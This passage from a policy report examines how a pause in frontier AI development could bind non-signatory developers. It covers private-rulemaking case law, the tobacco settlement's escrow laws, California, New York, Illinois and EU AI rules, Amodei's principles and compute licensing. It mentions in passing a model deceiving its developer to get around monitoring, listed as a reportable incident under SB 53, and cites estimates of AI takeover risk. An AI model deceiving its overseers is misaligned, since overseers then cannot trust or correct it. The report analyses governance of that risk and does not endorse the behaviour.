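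A law on horse racing shows how much depends on the government's power to change a private body's rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could only check for consistency with the Act. A federal appeals court struck down this arrangement in November 2022. Within six weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to alter the rules, and another appeals court then upheld the amended law. Disputes over the private authority's role in enforcement continued, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider them in light of the FCC decision.

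| Scheme | Who proposed the terms | Who had the final say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery Act codes | Trade associations | The President, with almost no standard to follow | Struck down, 1935 |
| Coal hours and wages | Large producers and miners | The same producers and miners | Struck down, 1936 |
| New York milk order | Secretary of Agriculture | The Secretary, with farmers able to block | Upheld, 1939 |
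| Coal prices | Boards of producers | A federal commission | Upheld, 1940 |
| Telephone subsidy charge | A private company | The FCC | Upheld, 2025 |

### The tobacco settlement and its outsiders

A legislature can also let companies stay out of an agreement but make staying out expensive. On 23 November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest American cigarette makers over the cost of treating smokers. The companies accepted limits on advertising and lobbying and promised annual payments totalling $206 billion. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief in Fifth Circuit Tobacco Master Settlement Case* puts the effect at about 35 cents a pack.

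Manufacturers that did not sign owed nothing and could advertise as before. They could charge less than the signatories and still make a good profit, as the competitive fringe does when large producers cut output. The four companies sold about 98% of American cigarettes in 1997. By 2003 they sold a little under 90%, and companies that had not signed had grown from less than 1% of the market to roughly 8%. The rest of the market belonged to smaller companies that had joined the settlement later.

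The negotiators had expected this. The settlement included a model law, which every settling state passed, that made each non-signatory deposit money for every cigarette it sold. The deposit was about 19 cents a pack in 1999 and 34 cents from 2003, before inflation. A bank held the money in escrow for 25 years in case the state won a claim against the manufacturer, then returned it. The deposit was roughly what the company would have paid as a signatory, according to the House Appropriations Committee (D)'s *Tobacco Settlement Fund* (2017), a briefing by Democratic legislators in Pennsylvania.

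States had a strong reason to collect, because only those that diligently enforced their escrow laws were sure to keep their full settlement payments. The signatories could pay less if their combined market share fell more than two percentage points below its 1997 level and economists found that the settlement was a significant cause. The reduction was three times the loss beyond two points, so a loss of eight points cut the payments by 18%. Disputes over the reductions went on for years. CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes* reported one deal that gave Philip Morris USA a credit of about $450 million, or 28% of the total for the original companies, which implies a total of about $1.6 billion.

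### How outsiders got their deposits back

A refund rule nearly defeated the escrow law. Signatories paid into a national pool, and each state received a fixed share. Maryland's version of the law let a non-signatory firm reclaim any deposits above the state's share of what the firm would have paid as a signatory.

For example, a company that sold ten million packs, all in a state with a 2% share, deposited $3.35 million at 33.5 cents a pack. If it had signed, it would have paid about the same amount into the national pool, and the state would have received 2% of that, or $67,000. The company could therefore take back almost $3.3 million. A company that sold the same number of packs across the country recovered far less.

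A panel of three retired federal judges described further weaknesses in the NPM Adjustment arbitration panel's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023):

- Deposits for a year's sales fell due the following April. A company could sell cheaply for up to 15 months, leave the state, and start again in another.
- A state could not get a court order against a company until it had knowingly broken the law twice.
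- Some manufacturers operated in countries with weak courts, where states could not serve papers or collect a judgment. Others claimed sovereign immunity.

Most states had repealed the refund rule by 2005. Missouri Foundation for Health's *Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Factsheet* (2016) noted that 45 states had repealed it and Missouri had not. States also drew up lists of approved manufacturers and could punish wholesalers and shops that sold other manufacturers' cigarettes. The panel called these lists very valuable. Even so, the signatories' market share was still more than two percentage points below its 1997 level in each year from 2005 to 2007.

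More than 50 companies eventually joined the settlement because staying out had become less attractive, but joining late could be hard. General Tobacco, the largest non-signatory when it joined in 2004, had to make the payments it would have owed on its sales if it had been a member from the start. It fell behind on its payments in 2006, and most states agreed to wait for the money before taking action.

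### Antitrust challenges to the settlement

Cigarette wholesalers, importers and small manufacturers sued repeatedly, arguing that the settlement and the escrow laws let the largest companies raise prices together. In *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court thought the wholesalers had described an antitrust violation. But the companies were not held liable, because the law protects businesses that jointly petition the government, and the court treated negotiating the settlement with the states as petitioning.

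Challenges to the escrow laws lasted longer. In 2004 a court in New York let importers' case proceed, but the state won after a trial, and an appeals court confirmed the result in 2010. Courts in California and Louisiana reached similar conclusions, mainly because antitrust law does not forbid states to restrict competition by statute. A pause that Congress extended by statute would be even safer from antitrust challenges, since Congress can override the antitrust laws.

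The tobacco model transfers only partly to AI. An escrow equalises costs, but signatories of a pause mainly lose progress rather than money. Even a deposit of $200 million a year, the amount Anthropic has agreed to pay Accenture for evaluation, would not stop a developer with several billion dollars from training. A deposit does suit audits and tests, where the aim is to stop non-signatories from saving money by skipping them.

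A 15-month delay before the law takes effect would also defeat the pause, because by the earlier estimates the strongest outside developer could catch up with the paused developers in four to 14 months. The approved list is the part most worth copying, because cloud companies and chip sellers could check it before accepting an order, as tobacco wholesalers did.

### Six conditions for a lawful extension

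The cases suggest the following requirements for an American order that binds AI developers who refuse to sign:

1. Congress names the activity and the harm. "Training above a stated level of computing, to prevent mass casualties" would be much safer than "responsible AI development".
2. A federal agency adopts the terms and can reject, change or add to them. The signatories may propose a draft or vote on whether to start the process.
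3. The agency publishes the draft, hears the developers it would bind, and gives written reasons based on evidence.
4. A developer can challenge the order in court.
5. The agency does the enforcing, and no signatory sees a rival's confidential information.
6. Every term serves the stated safety purpose. Prices, pay and market shares stay out.

Congress would also be wise to set an end date, although none of the cases requires one. In Europe, by contrast, the law binds every large developer directly, and a Code of Practice gives signatories one way to comply.

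### Testing a sample clause

No legislator has proposed the clause below. It puts the six conditions into a form short enough to examine.

> (a) A covered developer is anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used to train any model it builds on. (b) If developers with most of the computing used for such training in the United States submit an agreement to slow that training, the Secretary of Commerce shall publish the agreement and hold a public hearing within 30 days. (c) The Secretary may apply to all covered developers any term, as submitted or as changed, that the evidence shows is necessary to prevent a model from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. (d) No term may fix prices, pay or market shares, or give a developer access to a competitor's confidential information. (e) Only the Secretary may enforce the order. A covered developer may challenge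 it in a federal appeals court. (f) The order ends after 12 months unless the Secretary repeats this procedure.

**Delegation.** Paragraphs (a) and (c) limit the Secretary to one activity and one kind of harm. The Recovery Act had no such limits. "Comparable damage" is vague, and a dollar amount would make it more precise. Producing the evidence would be harder, because no frontier model has caused a mass-casualty event. The Secretary would have to rely on test results and on incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

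**Power over rivals.** By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had almost three quarters of the computing used by the five signatory laboratories, so they might be able to start the process without Meta or xAI. *Rock Royal* permits this, because starting the process does not decide its outcome. But the clause lets the leading companies prevent an order by never submitting an agreement, so Congress might want to let the Secretary act alone.

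**Who is covered.** Safe Superintelligence would fall under the clause once it trained a large enough model, even without a product or revenue. So would a two-person company that slightly adapted Kimi K3.1 Pro, if Moonshot used more than 10²⁶ operations to build that model. The clause could count earlier training only for developers that add at least 10²⁴ operations of their own, which takes about 320 H100s running for 90 days. That would exempt almost all small adaptations, although a skilled group could still improve an open model while staying below the new limit.

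Extending an agreement by law takes time, and the New York milk order took three months from the first hearing. If an AI order took as long and the signatories halted fully in the meantime, an outsider that started four months behind and did its own research would be a month from catching up. A former signatory that started two months behind would already have caught up. The companies could avoid this by writing an agreement that takes effect on the day of the order. They would then slow down because the government required it, and their joint proposal would probably count as protected petitioning. That protection would not cover an informal slowdown while they waited.

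Foreign developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek would not have to obey the order when they train in China. Congress could extend the order to models sold in the United States, but a Chinese developer could give up those sales and continue training.

### The objection that incumbents would write the rules

Even a lawful order could favour the companies that drafted it. The Recovery Act forbade codes that promoted monopoly or oppressed small firms. Yet in 1934 a review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that large companies dominated the codes and used them against smaller ones. Critics can also point to the tobacco settlement, whose signatories agreed to the text of the escrow law, which aimed to remove their competitive disadvantage. States then lost money when small manufacturers gained customers.

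In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao dismiss the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse". One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey preferred rules that the government sets in advance, saying the leading developers had already shown that preventing harm was not their motive.

The signatories would be bound too, and a ceiling on capability would restrict the leaders most at first, since they are about to cross it. But not every term is neutral. Anthropic has never published a model's weights, so a ban on publishing them would not change what it does, while Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines depend on publication. The agency should therefore ask which signatories would have to change their behaviour under each term, and demand much stronger evidence of danger if none would.

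The agency also needs staff who can judge the technical claims, or it can make little use of its power to change the draft. The FCC has regulated telephone companies since 1934 and could check the calculation it received in 2025. No American agency has comparable experience of frontier training, and most people with that experience work for the signatories. Congress could pay for independent evaluators and publish their advice alongside the companies' draft. It could also make the agency disclose its meetings with signatories and give outside developers money to hire their own experts. These steps would delay the order, which is another reason to prepare it before a pause begins.

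## Whom existing and proposed AI laws would cover

Some laws already bind AI developers that have not signed any agreement. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and the European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Coverage under all four laws depends on training compute, and the three state laws also have a revenue test.

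### The thresholds in four laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

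New York and Illinois copied both numbers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would narrow it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the amended Act applies when a developer builds, deploys or runs a model at least partly in New York. It still exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the third state law built on the same template.

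The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on models above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's 10²⁶ threshold, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The developer of a model above the EU threshold can argue that it does not pose the "systemic risk" that the Act presumes. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. The Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, regardless of the company's revenue or where it is based.

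| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | In force | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
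| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York penalties are from BillTrack50's summary of the bill as it stood in January 2026, and the Illinois penalties are from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

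Both compute thresholds are well below today's frontier models, which a critic quoted in Hot Air puts at about 10²⁷ operations. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. These costs fall as chips get cheaper, so both thresholds cover more developers each year.

### What officials can stop under these laws

No official in California can order a developer to stop training or withhold a model. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

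Even the incident reports would miss some serious events. To count, an incident must usually have killed or injured someone or caused more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and might not have qualified.

One clause in SB 53 could give a pause some legal force. It requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and comply with a framework. If a company promised in its framework to halt training once a model reached a stated level of hacking skill, and then carried on, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. Signatories could therefore write a pause's safety conditions into their frameworks, which would give the state grounds to enforce them. A company could still change its framework if it published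 the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The clause would not hold non-signatories to the pause's conditions, because they would not have written them into their frameworks.

New York came closer to adopting a power to stop releases. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped the ban and replaced the text with one modelled on California's.

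Illinois went further than California in checking developers. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by its first chamber, bars auditors with a financial interest in the company and shortens the deadline for most incident reports to 72 hours. That version also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state from 2027 without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but a company can meet the requirement by filing accurate paperwork and paying the fee, without slowing development.

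The European Commission has more power than any of the states. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, but it cannot halt a training run in California or Beijing.

### Five invented developers

A useful way to read the thresholds is to apply them to developers of the kinds that a pause would leave out:

- **The spin-out** has raised $5 billion and sells nothing. It works only in San Francisco and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.
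- **The open-weight company** has revenue of $120 million. It trained its best model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights worldwide.
- **The Chinese laboratory** trained its model in China with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has revenue of $900 million and sells access in the United States and Europe.
- **The university group** downloads an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, adds 10²³ of its own, and publishes the method.
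- **The cloud company** earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year and has trained its own model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It sells the model everywhere.

| Developer | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-out | Light duties only | No | No | No |
| Open-weight company | No | No | No | Yes, systemic-risk duties |
| Chinese laboratory | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Yes, systemic-risk duties |
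| University group | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud company | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Yes, systemic-risk duties |

The cloud company is the only one of the five that every law covers and that regulators can easily hold to those laws. Microsoft and Amazon would be in much the same position, so the best-equipped American developers outside the White House Accord already have legal disclosure duties.

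The Chinese laboratory's row looks the same, but the states would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets, as they did with foreign cigarette makers under the tobacco settlement. The state laws also give officials no way to block the laboratory's service. The Commission could remove the service from the European market. The laboratory would lose customers, but its next training run would not be affected.

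California's SB 53 does not cover the university group, which used only a two-thousandth of the total computing. The original training run counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. The sample clause for extending an agreement was too broad, since it would have covered a two-person company that slightly adapted Kimi. SB 53's wording avoids that, but it also exempts a capable group that makes a strong open model stronger. The EU's guidelines similarly treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original computing.

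The open-weight company is the only one of the five that one threshold covers and the other does not. Its best model is well behind the frontier, so the state laws do not cover it. During a long pause, though, it would be among the companies catching up with the signatories.

### What a revenue threshold misses

The spin-out is the most worrying developer for a pause, yet it has the fewest duties of the companies in the test that trained above 10²⁶ operations. It has to report incidents in California and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases something, or a safety framework while its revenue stays at zero.

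Safe Superintelligence is a real example, since it could stay below the revenue line for as long as it chose to sell nothing.

Revenue also comes late at companies that do sell. Claude 3 Opus took first place in the Arena ranking in March 2024. Press reports put Anthropic's annualized revenue at roughly $100 million at the end of 2023, so Anthropic would have counted as a small developer under SB 53's test. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that began selling in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December would have only the lighter duties until January 2028, when a pause might already be over.

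The affiliates rule closes part of the gap. xAI had little revenue of its own when it caught up with the leaders in early 2025, but Elon Musk also controlled X, whose sales were well above $500 million, so xAI would probably have counted as large. Investors who don't control a company are not affiliates, so Nvidia's $5 billion investment would not affect whether Safe Superintelligence counts as large.

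The revenue test can also give odd results in the other direction. Stanford University takes in billions of dollars a year, mostly from patients, endowment income and research grants. If one of its laboratories trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California's definitions could place the university in the more heavily regulated class while the spin-out stayed in the lighter one.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes so that the heavier class applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". The spin-out is well resourced in the ordinary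 sense. The department can recommend a different test, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

A developer's revenue is close to irrelevant in a law meant to stop anyone from overtaking the paused companies, but lawmakers had good reasons to use it in laws about paperwork. Companies already report revenue, auditors check it, and a start-up can tell in advance whether it will be covered. Compliance costs also fall on companies with sales to pay for them.

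### Covering companies by what they spend on research

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a law that would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passes a set amount. The company's duties would cover its activities as a whole, including how it guards research secrets and whether insiders could sabotage its safety systems. They compare this with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose products change faster than legislators can describe them.

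They begin by pointing out that training compute is a weak proxy for danger. Shortly after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Such models also do better when given more compute while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

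Counting the operations is also difficult. A legislator has to decide whether to include the computing that produced synthetic training data, and whether to count a failed run that the developer restarted. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a second model below the threshold, someone has to decide whether the second model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but they worry that three states could answer them in three different ways, and that companies would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

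The proposed rule is meant mainly for gathering evidence about risk, and the substance of its duties is left open. But the idea also suits a pause. For instance, the AI Futures Project's proposed limit on how a company divides its computing only makes sense if it applies to the company's whole computing budget.

A spending test gives different results for the five developers. The table applies two invented thresholds to each developer's assumed yearly research spending, including computing.

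| Developer | Yearly AI research spending | Covered above $1 billion | Covered above $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-out | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight company | $300 million | No | Yes |
| Chinese laboratory | $700 million | No | Yes, if anyone can check its accounts |
| University group | $5 million | No | No |
| Cloud company | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |

The main gain is that the spin-out now has the same duties as the cloud company, whether or not it sells anything. The Chinese laboratory trained a larger model than the spin-out but is not covered at the higher threshold because it spends less. Engineers' salaries are lower in China, and followers can skip some expensive experiments. A spending test therefore most often misses the developers that rely most on frontier developers' work. An American agency would also find it hardest to inspect their financial records.

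Lowering the threshold to $250 million would cover the laboratory and the open-weight company. It would also cover businesses with large research budgets and no interest in frontier AI, such as carmakers working on self-driving vehicles. A law could exclude them by applying only to companies that both spend that much and have a general-purpose model above some modest compute level.

Companies could try to understate their research spending. A developer might book research as customer support, accept discounted chips from an investor, or move a team to a separate company. A law could value donated computing at market prices and count affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 does with revenue. Tax rules would also help. The United States gives companies tax breaks for research expenses, and a developer that claimed them would find it awkward to report a much smaller figure to the safety regulator.

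A spending test should also use the current year's budget. If it used the previous year's figures, as SB 53 does, a spin-out founded in January could train for its first year without being covered.

### The EU Code of Practice and the companies that refused it

The EU has a voluntary AI code backed by a binding law. Independent experts invited by the Commission drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral did not sign the White House Accord a year later.

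Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the safety chapter and declined the other two, objecting in particular to the copyright rules. None of the large Chinese developers signed.

The Act still applies to a company that refuses to sign the Code. Meta, which refused, must still document its models, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. For a model with systemic risk, it must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Because Meta can't rely on the Code to show compliance, it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission said in 2025 that companies that had not signed the Code could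 expect more requests for information.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power under these rules to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine would have been close to $5 billion. The equivalent penalty in California is $1 million.

The Code's safety chapter also contains something like a conditional pause. Each signatory sets its own levels of acceptable risk, which can be generous, and promises to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges that the risk stays within them. Even so, this commitment is firmer than any in the White House Accord's four layers of control, because it covers the decision to continue development.

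The EU AI Act has two large gaps for a pause. First, a developer can avoid it by staying out of the European market, as Meta did with some models in 2024 when it withheld the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 from European users. The Act also does not cover a laboratory that sells nothing. Second, models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Congress could borrow the structure and fix the first gap by attaching the duty to training in the United States. The law would set a ceiling for every covered developer and accept the industry agreement as one way to comply. A company that preferred its own method would have to show that the method kept it below the same ceiling. This would avoid much of the trouble with the Depression-era codes, because the duty would come from Congress and the signatories' text would bind only those who chose it. Equivalence would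 also be easier to judge than in Europe, because a regulator can test in days whether a model is above a stated capability score, while comparing two safety programmes can take months.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", so his proposals are for a slower pace and a government that can say no. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Hot Air between them set out the five:

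1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block both release and internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, on the model of bank supervisors.
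4. A new model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to build its successors for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. A qualified agency would set capability levels and the safety and security measures required at each one, and would block the training or deployment of models that lacked them.

The second and fifth principles would let an official stop a training run, which none of the three state laws does. Amodei prefers blocking to limits on computing, so the fifth would act as a ceiling that rises when a developer meets the safety conditions.

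The waiting period is milder than it looks, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If a company finished a significantly more capable model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep its newest model out of capability research for a third to a half of the time. Stanton reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, considers even the longer periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams (2026), because nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the testing. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models case by case could give risky development official approval.

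Amodei says the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air lists those companies as Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which would add one important company from outside the Accord's five laboratories. The rules would cover the cloud company in the test but not the university group. They would cover the spin-out once its model came near the frontier, even if it had no sales. The open-weight company would be free to catch up until it reached the first capability level, as Amodei intends.

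The definition of a frontier company could change who is covered. The critic quoted in Hot Air claims that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of the computing used to train current frontier models. Anthropic has not published such a draft, so the claim is unconfirmed. If it is right, the law would cover the open-weight company from the start, along with anyone who spends about $14 million on a training run. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise to leave smaller developers alone.

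No version of the plan covers the Chinese laboratory's training in China. Amodei instead wants to address it with tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, an end to remote access to data centres, better protection of weights and action against distillation. He still wants a binding law for American developers, because he thinks one unsafe company could endanger the public even if the others behave safely.

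He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Under that standard, officials could rarely have stopped a model before it was dangerous, and states could not have made up for this with their own laws.

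### The Sanders–Casar ban and the prospects in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress puts comprehensive federal regulation in place. Of the proposals now before Congress or the public, it comes closest to a pause that binds everyone.

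A ban on a kind of AI has no revenue or spending threshold, so it would cover both the spin-out and the cloud company. Whether the open-weight company and the university group had to stop would depend on how the law defined "advanced" development. A broad definition could halt ordinary research at companies years behind the frontier, while a narrow one would need the same capability measurements as Amodei's fifth principle. The Chinese laboratory could continue in China. Because the pause has no fixed end date, American developers would have to wait for Congress while their lead shrank. The earlier estimates suggest that a full halt might erase that lead in about a year.

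A bill on safety reviews failed to pass on 29 September, the day of the White House Accord. Which developers a review requirement covers depends on when the review takes place. A review of models before release would not cover a developer with nothing to release, which is why the spin-out is not covered in Europe. A review of training plans could cover such a developer while officials still have time to object.

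Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any regulation, in which case supporters would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate after seeing the results of inaction. But a federal duty to slow down is unlikely to take effect in early 2027, when the Accord's companies are due to have their minimum internal standards in place.

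## Licensing large-scale computing

A compute licence is the government permission a company needs to use or sell computing power above a set threshold. Under the state laws on frontier AI, a developer can train a model first and file the paperwork afterwards. With a licensing system, an official could refuse the training run before it began. The refusal would bind even a developer that had signed no agreement, because training without a licence would be illegal.

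The government could license developers, their computing suppliers, or both. A **training licence** would allow a developer to carry out one training run. A **supplier licence** would allow a data centre or cloud company to sell large amounts of computing if it checks its customers' training licences. American explosives law already regulates both sellers and buyers, requiring dealers to have a licence and buyers to have a licence or permit. The closest equivalent in force for AI is the November 2026 export rule on remote access, which covers Chinese and other restricted customers but not American ones.

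### Applying for a training licence

The procedure below illustrates how a licence could work, and no country has adopted it. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a start-up wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶. It would need about 64,000 H100 chips for 90 days, which would cost about $280 million to rent.

1. The start-up tells the agency how many operations it plans, where the chips are, who owns the company, which existing model it will build on, and how capable it expects the new model to be.
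2. The agency checks the figures against the chip order and compares the expected capability with the legal ceiling. It has a fixed time to reply, such as 30 days, and must give written reasons.
3. If the agency approves the run, it attaches conditions. The start-up might have to test the unfinished model at set points, protect its weights, and stop if a test score passes the ceiling.
4. The start-up reports the result. If it wants to use more computing than it declared, for example on further reinforcement learning, it has to apply again.

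During a pause, the agency would refuse any run that it expected to exceed the ceiling, but its forecasts would sometimes be wrong. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that developers can roughly predict a model's average error from its data and computing, but that models occasionally gain abilities nobody predicted. The tests during training would therefore matter more than the estimate in the application.

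### Applying for a supplier licence

Suppose the law covers any company that can offer a single customer more than 10,000 H100s. The company would apply once for a data centre licence and renew it each year. It would have to show who owns it, how it measures customers' use, and that it can cut a customer off. Before starting up a large cluster, it would check the customer's training licence with the agency. It would also report each large customer's total use every month.

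The monthly totals are necessary because a customer with exactly 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days without exceeding the chip limit. They would also let the agency find a developer that split a run among several cloud companies, without those companies having to share customer information with one another.

An operator that broke the rules would risk its whole business, while a developer would risk mainly one project, so operators would have good reason to be careful even with a customer who paid well. If the agency stopped issuing training licences above the ceiling, every licensed operator would have to turn away the same customers, without the boycott risk described earlier.

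### Which outside developers each licence covers

| Outside developer | Training licence | Supplier licence |
|---|---|---|
| American start-up renting chips at home | Yes | Yes |
| Company training in its own data centre | Yes | Only if the law treats its own use as a sale |
| American company renting chips abroad | Yes, but officials may not notice the run | Only if the foreign data centre needs a US licence |
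| Chinese laboratory training in China | No | No, except through controls on chip exports |
| Small group improving an open model with a few dozen chips | No | No |

The two licences work best together. An American company needs a training licence wherever it trains, but the agency depends on the company to apply. Through supplier licences, officials learn about runs whose developers did not apply, but only at data centres that the law covers.

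### The AI Futures Project's four options

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI. They were not yet asking any company to slow down, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The AI Futures Project responded in August with *How to pace the US frontier*. Under its plan, the government would set limits for the frontier companies, and auditors with wide access to the companies would check compliance. The plan does not license each training run, but a licensing agency could use the same limits as licence conditions.

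The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the hardest, choosing either the second or the third along the way.

1. **A temporary halt.** Companies would spend all their computing on running existing models for outside customers. Nobody would have to judge which research was safe, because there would be no computing for research of any kind. A company could still prepare for the restart by generating training data in advance, and its engineers could go on making models cheaper to run.
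2. **Minimum shares of computing.** Companies would meet the minimums described earlier, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay for the work and then give it to its competitors, so auditors would not need to decide whether each project was really about safety. The safety share would start at about 5% while the auditors learned how to run the system.
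3. **Only older models for AI research.** Companies would follow the nine-month rule described earlier.
4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month.

The group considers the limit on risk the best option if officials implement it well, because a company could then move faster by making its work safer. It illustrates the 1% figure with an 18-month period of very fast progress, in which good rules cut the total risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% comes to about 0.9% per company per month. If the rules stretched the period to three years, the same total would come to about 0.5%. The group calls its limit "enormously high" and notes that aviation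 regulators accept a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The temporary halt would restrict a developer with no product more than the signatories, which could keep earning money from the models they already sell. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would have no customers to serve, so it would have to leave its chips idle, rent them out, or run someone else's model on them.

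### Whether the government already has the power

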